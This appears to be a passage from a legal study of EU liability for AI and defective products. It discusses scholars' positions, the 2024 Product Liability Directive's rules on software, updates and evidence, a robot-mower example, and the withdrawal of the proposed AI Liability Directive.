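In her own chapter, also from 2022, Wendehorst discusses a different problem, liability for violations of fundamental rights. Most of the debate concerns injuries and property damage, and this area is largely unexplored. She argues that AI safety law could become the main basis for such liability if legislators first changed it in several respects. Whether the producer or the operator was liable would then depend partly on which of them had breached its safety duties. For example, a recruitment program might discriminate because of its training data, or because an employer used it for something it was not meant to do.

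Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, would set the boundary of strict liability elsewhere. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, calls the Commission's approach "half-hearted" because it relies mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wants a single regulation instead of two directives, and genuinely strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. A credit-scoring system, by contrast, is supposed to identify applicants the bank should turn down, so there he would only presume a defect and causation, and let the defendant disprove them.

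This distinction answers much of Beckers and Teubner's objection that strict liability would make people pay for losses from lawful decisions. But Hacker would generally hold consumers liable only for ordinary fault. A family that owned a self-driving car would then be better protected from liability than under the 2019 introduction, which favours keeping the car's user strictly liable.

The evidence from 2019 and from Schulze's solo chapter of 2022 suggests that he is closer to the expert group than to Wagner. The layered approach makes both the operator and the producer liable and lets the operator's insurer recover from the producer. The Commission's proposals covered product liability and fault-based liability, but left strict liability for operators to national law until the review.

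The layered approach is better for victims than Wagner's solution but probably more expensive to run, since both parties need insurance and their insurers may sue each other. It does not make a defect in a learning system any easier to prove, but the task of proving it would pass from the injured pedestrian to an insurance company, which can hire engineers and has seen similar accidents before. Koch and colleagues expect that special rules for AI may matter most in the insurer's later claim against the producer.

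## The new Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn AI proposal, 2024 to 2026

The Commission proposed two directives in September 2022, but only the one on product liability became law. The EU institutions agreed on its content by the end of 2023. Wagner finds it a mystery that industry put up so little resistance to losing the concessions it had won in 1985, such as the option of a cap on liability. One of his explanations is that Europeans now import most of their consumer goods, so the rules mainly affect producers in China and elsewhere. He also reports that the Commission chose to focus liability on producers rather than operators only after a controversial discussion between its directorate-general for the internal market and the one for justice, where Staudenmayer works.

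### Dates and national laws

The Parliament and the Council signed the 2024 Directive on 23 October 2024. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and Member States have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. The Directive's original wording applied it to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 Directive continued to apply only to those marketed before that date. Neither directive would have covered a product marketed on 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

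Which rules apply depends on when the individual item was first supplied on the EU market. If an importer delivers a robot to a shop in November 2026, the 1985 Directive applies even if a customer buys the robot the following spring. Claims under that directive expire after ten years, so it will matter until late 2036.

Germany is ready for the new Directive. The Bundestag passed a new Product Liability Act in October 2026, which Nicolas (2026) describes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria is late in passing its own law. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger who develops software, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October but that there was still no government bill on 4 December. An EU directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against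 another, so Austrian victims would have to rely on the old statute until a new one passes. The courts must, however, interpret the old statute in line with the Directive as far as they can.

With few exceptions, Article 3 forbids Member States to give victims more or less protection than the Directive does, so national laws should differ little in content.

### Software, data and the firms that are liable

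The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether customers buy it on a disc, download it or use it over the internet. This settles the question about data carriers that Schulze discussed in 2022. Providers of AI systems count as producers. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

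Information is still not a product, but Article 4 treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. So if the producer of a self-driving car provides the map service or has agreed to its integration, the producer is liable when wrong map data, such as an outdated speed limit, makes the car unsafe. The three authors had left the speed limit case open in 2019.

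Under Article 8, the victim can sue the producer of the finished product or of a defective component. If the producer is based outside the EU, the importer and the producer's authorised representative are also liable, and if neither exists, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A shop, like some online platforms, is liable if it fails to name one of these firms or its own supplier within a month. The Directive calls all these firms except the platforms "economic operators", a term that does not refer to the person who runs an AI system.

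These rules partly resolve Schulze's doubt about AI whose parts come from different firms. When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But if the user adds a program without the device producer's consent, that producer is not liable for defects in the program, and the victim may again have to find out which part failed.

### Learning and updates after the sale

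Article 7 keeps the old test of the safety that people are entitled to expect, but adds circumstances for the court to consider. These include the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after the sale and, if the producer kept control of the product after the sale, the moment that control ended. This removes much of the difficulty that arose when courts had to judge a learning system as it was on the first day.

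It is less clear when learned behaviour amounts to a defect. According to recital 32, a producer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Taken literally, this would make the producer pay for every injury that learned behaviour causes. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and Article 7 lists learning as one circumstance among many. A court might therefore ask whether a better design would have prevented the accident, which is close to a negligence test. This could easily revive the old disagreement between Taschner and Wagner about how strict product liability really is.

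The Directive is clearer about defences. A producer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another firm. During that time it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was the product's software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update necessary for safety. The Directive does not, however, oblige producers to provide updates.

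The new directive keeps the development-risk defence but narrows it. Under recital 52, the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect while the producer still controlled the product. A producer that sells a robot in 2027 and keeps updating it could not rely on the state of knowledge in 2027 if researchers identified the danger in 2029. Article 11 is worded more loosely. It refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, and producers will probably argue about the meaning of "or".

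Claims still expire ten years after the product enters the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40 an AI system's own learning can count as such a modification.

Wagner calls the Directive "nothing less than a complete overhaul" of the old one. He sees a coherent principle behind these changes, that liability should follow control. This principle explains the rules on updates better than it explains the decision to leave operators out.

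### Evidence and presumptions

The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. But once the victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can order the defendant to present it in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a large file of sensor readings. The court must also protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

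Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

The second of these includes products that lack a legally required logging function, so part of the expert group's idea about missing records has become law. Causation is also presumed if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect.

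Article 10(4) contains the most important presumption for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the victim only has to show that they are likely. The victim can establish this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

How much this helps claimants depends on national law. Where courts normally require near certainty, as in Germany, having to show only a likelihood greatly eases the burden of proof. Where claimants already win if their account is more probable than not, the difference may be small. The Directive does not define what degree of probability counts as "likely".

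### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. It removes the €500 deduction for property damage and the option for member states to cap liability. A freelance designer can now claim for a laptop she used mainly for work if a defective charger she bought separately sets it on fire, but not if a defect in the laptop itself caused the fire. She cannot claim for lost files that she used in her work.

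The new Directive still gives no claim for damage to business property, such as the farmer's drowned crop. Wagner considers this a missed opportunity and sees no good reason to treat business property worse than private property. National tort law will have to cover such damage, so the two parallel systems of producer liability will continue. The Directive also gives no claim for discrimination, violations of privacy or purely financial loss.

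Article 5 also allows a claim by someone who has taken over the victim's rights, such as an insurer. This suits the layered system in the 2019 introduction. If an operator's insurer pays the victim and national law transfers the victim's claim to it, the insurer can sue the producer and use the new rules on evidence. Article 2 leaves room for the rest of that system by preserving national claims based on grounds other than a defect, so Member States can still make operators strictly liable.

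### A robot mower injures a visitor

The following illustration is not Schulze's. A couple in Münster buys a robot mower that came onto the market in 2027. The mower learns its routes from a camera and receives updates from its producer. By its second summer, it has learned to take a shortcut across the garden path, where it cuts a visitor's foot. She has medical costs and loses three weeks' wages.

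| Rules | Defendant | What the visitor must prove | Main way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 Directive (if the mower were older) | Producer | Injury, defect and causal link | The defect arose after the sale, or nobody could have discovered it |
| 2024 Directive | Producer | The same, with disclosure and presumptions | The mower was as safe as people could expect |
| National fault liability | Usually the owners | Injury, carelessness and causal link | The owners took reasonable care |
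| Strict operator liability (hypothetical) | The owners as operators | The mower's operation caused the injury | Force majeure |

Under the 1985 Directive, the visitor would have to prove that the mower was defective, probably with an expert's help, and the Directive gave her no right to see the producer's records. The producer could still escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, when the mower learned the short cut. The 2024 Directive gives her access to the relevant records. She could also argue that driving over a foot is an obvious malfunction, or rely on the presumption for complex cases. The producer could no longer rely on the defence that the defect arose later.

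The visitor's claim could be more complicated if the producer had issued a corrective update that the owners never installed. If the mower was defective from the start, the owners' carelessness does not reduce the producer's liability to her. But if the only defect is the missing update, recital 51 suggests that the producer is not liable, because installing it was beyond the producer's control. She would then have to sue the owners for fault, and would probably have a good chance of winning.

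If the owners had installed every update and followed the instructions, a fault claim against them would probably fail. Strict liability would solve this problem, but Germany has no such rule for mowers. The expert group did not want one for smart home appliances, and the Parliament's draft would have imposed strict liability only if mowers were on the high-risk list.

If the visitor cannot show a defect merely because the evidence is too complicated, Article 10(4) may still save her claim. But the records might show that she stepped backwards from behind a hedge, too suddenly for any mower on the market to stop in time. In that case, the producer owes her nothing under either Directive, and a careful owner owes her nothing under fault-based liability. Health insurance and sick pay may cover much of her loss, but nobody pays her for the pain. The compensation schemes mentioned in Article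 8 would not help, because they are for victims of defective products.

Under strict operator liability, the owners or their insurer would pay, though perhaps less if she had been careless. The new Directive narrows the gap that the three authors identified in 2019 but doesn't close it. It is doubtful that the gap is worth closing for garden mowers. The case is stronger for heavy delivery robots, which strangers meet on the pavement every day.

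### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The proposed AI Liability Directive would not have helped the visitor against careful owners either, since it only eased proof of fault. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme for the year that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It did not claim that existing law had solved the problem, and said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

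Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for the proposal in the Parliament's legal affairs committee, called the decision to withdraw it a strategic mistake. Civil society groups asked the Commission to start work on new rules, while technology industry associations welcomed the withdrawal.

Ten days before the announcement, Wagner (2025) wrote in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* that he saw no good reason for another liability directive. He argues that Germany's equal treatment act already provides a working remedy for discrimination. He also argues that personality rights, such as privacy and reputation, should stay under national law because courts must balance them against other constitutional rights.

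This argument relies heavily on German law, although the proposal covered the whole EU. It also omits purely financial loss without explanation, though Wagner himself counts claims for such loss among the proposal's main uses. The withdrawal makes a real difference to the mortgage applicant who lost her deposit because of the bank's AI system. She has no claim under the 2024 Directive and must now prove, under ordinary national rules, that the bank was at fault and that this fault affected the system's decision.

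Andrea Bertolini, an Italian private law scholar, drew the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee published in July 2025. He favours strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. Victims would not have to find out who caused the accident, and only one party would need to insure against their claims. His approach is also simpler than the Parliament's 2020 draft, under which a frontend and a backend operator could both be liable. The difficulty is choosing the operator. If the law chose the company that trains and updates the system, the result would be close to Wagner's preference for holding producers liable, but without requiring a defect. If it chose the person who uses the system, Wagner's objection about control would apply again.

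### Schulze after 2023

Schulze's texts on AI liability discussed here all predate the adoption of the 2024 Directive and the withdrawal of the AI proposal. They allow an informed guess about what he would welcome, such as the inclusion of software, but they contain no judgement on either event. He also did not take part when the Bundestag's legal affairs committee collected expert opinions on the German bill in April 2026. *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) contains five statements, including one by Wagner and one by Wendehorst.

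More recently, Schulze returned to contract law with Lohsse and Staudenmayer. *AI-Contracting* (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, 2026), the ninth volume of the Münster Colloquia, collects papers on contracts concluded by or with AI systems. The contributors mainly consider how far existing civil law applies to such contracts. They examine how these contracts are formed, what information a business must give beforehand and when consumers can withdraw. They also consider whether new regulation is necessary in practice.

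Like the 2019 volume, this one starts with what existing law can do, but the typical harm is different. If a shop's purchasing program orders ten thousand lamps instead of one hundred, the shop loses money, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The 2024 Directive therefore does not apply, and the first question is whether the order binds the shop.
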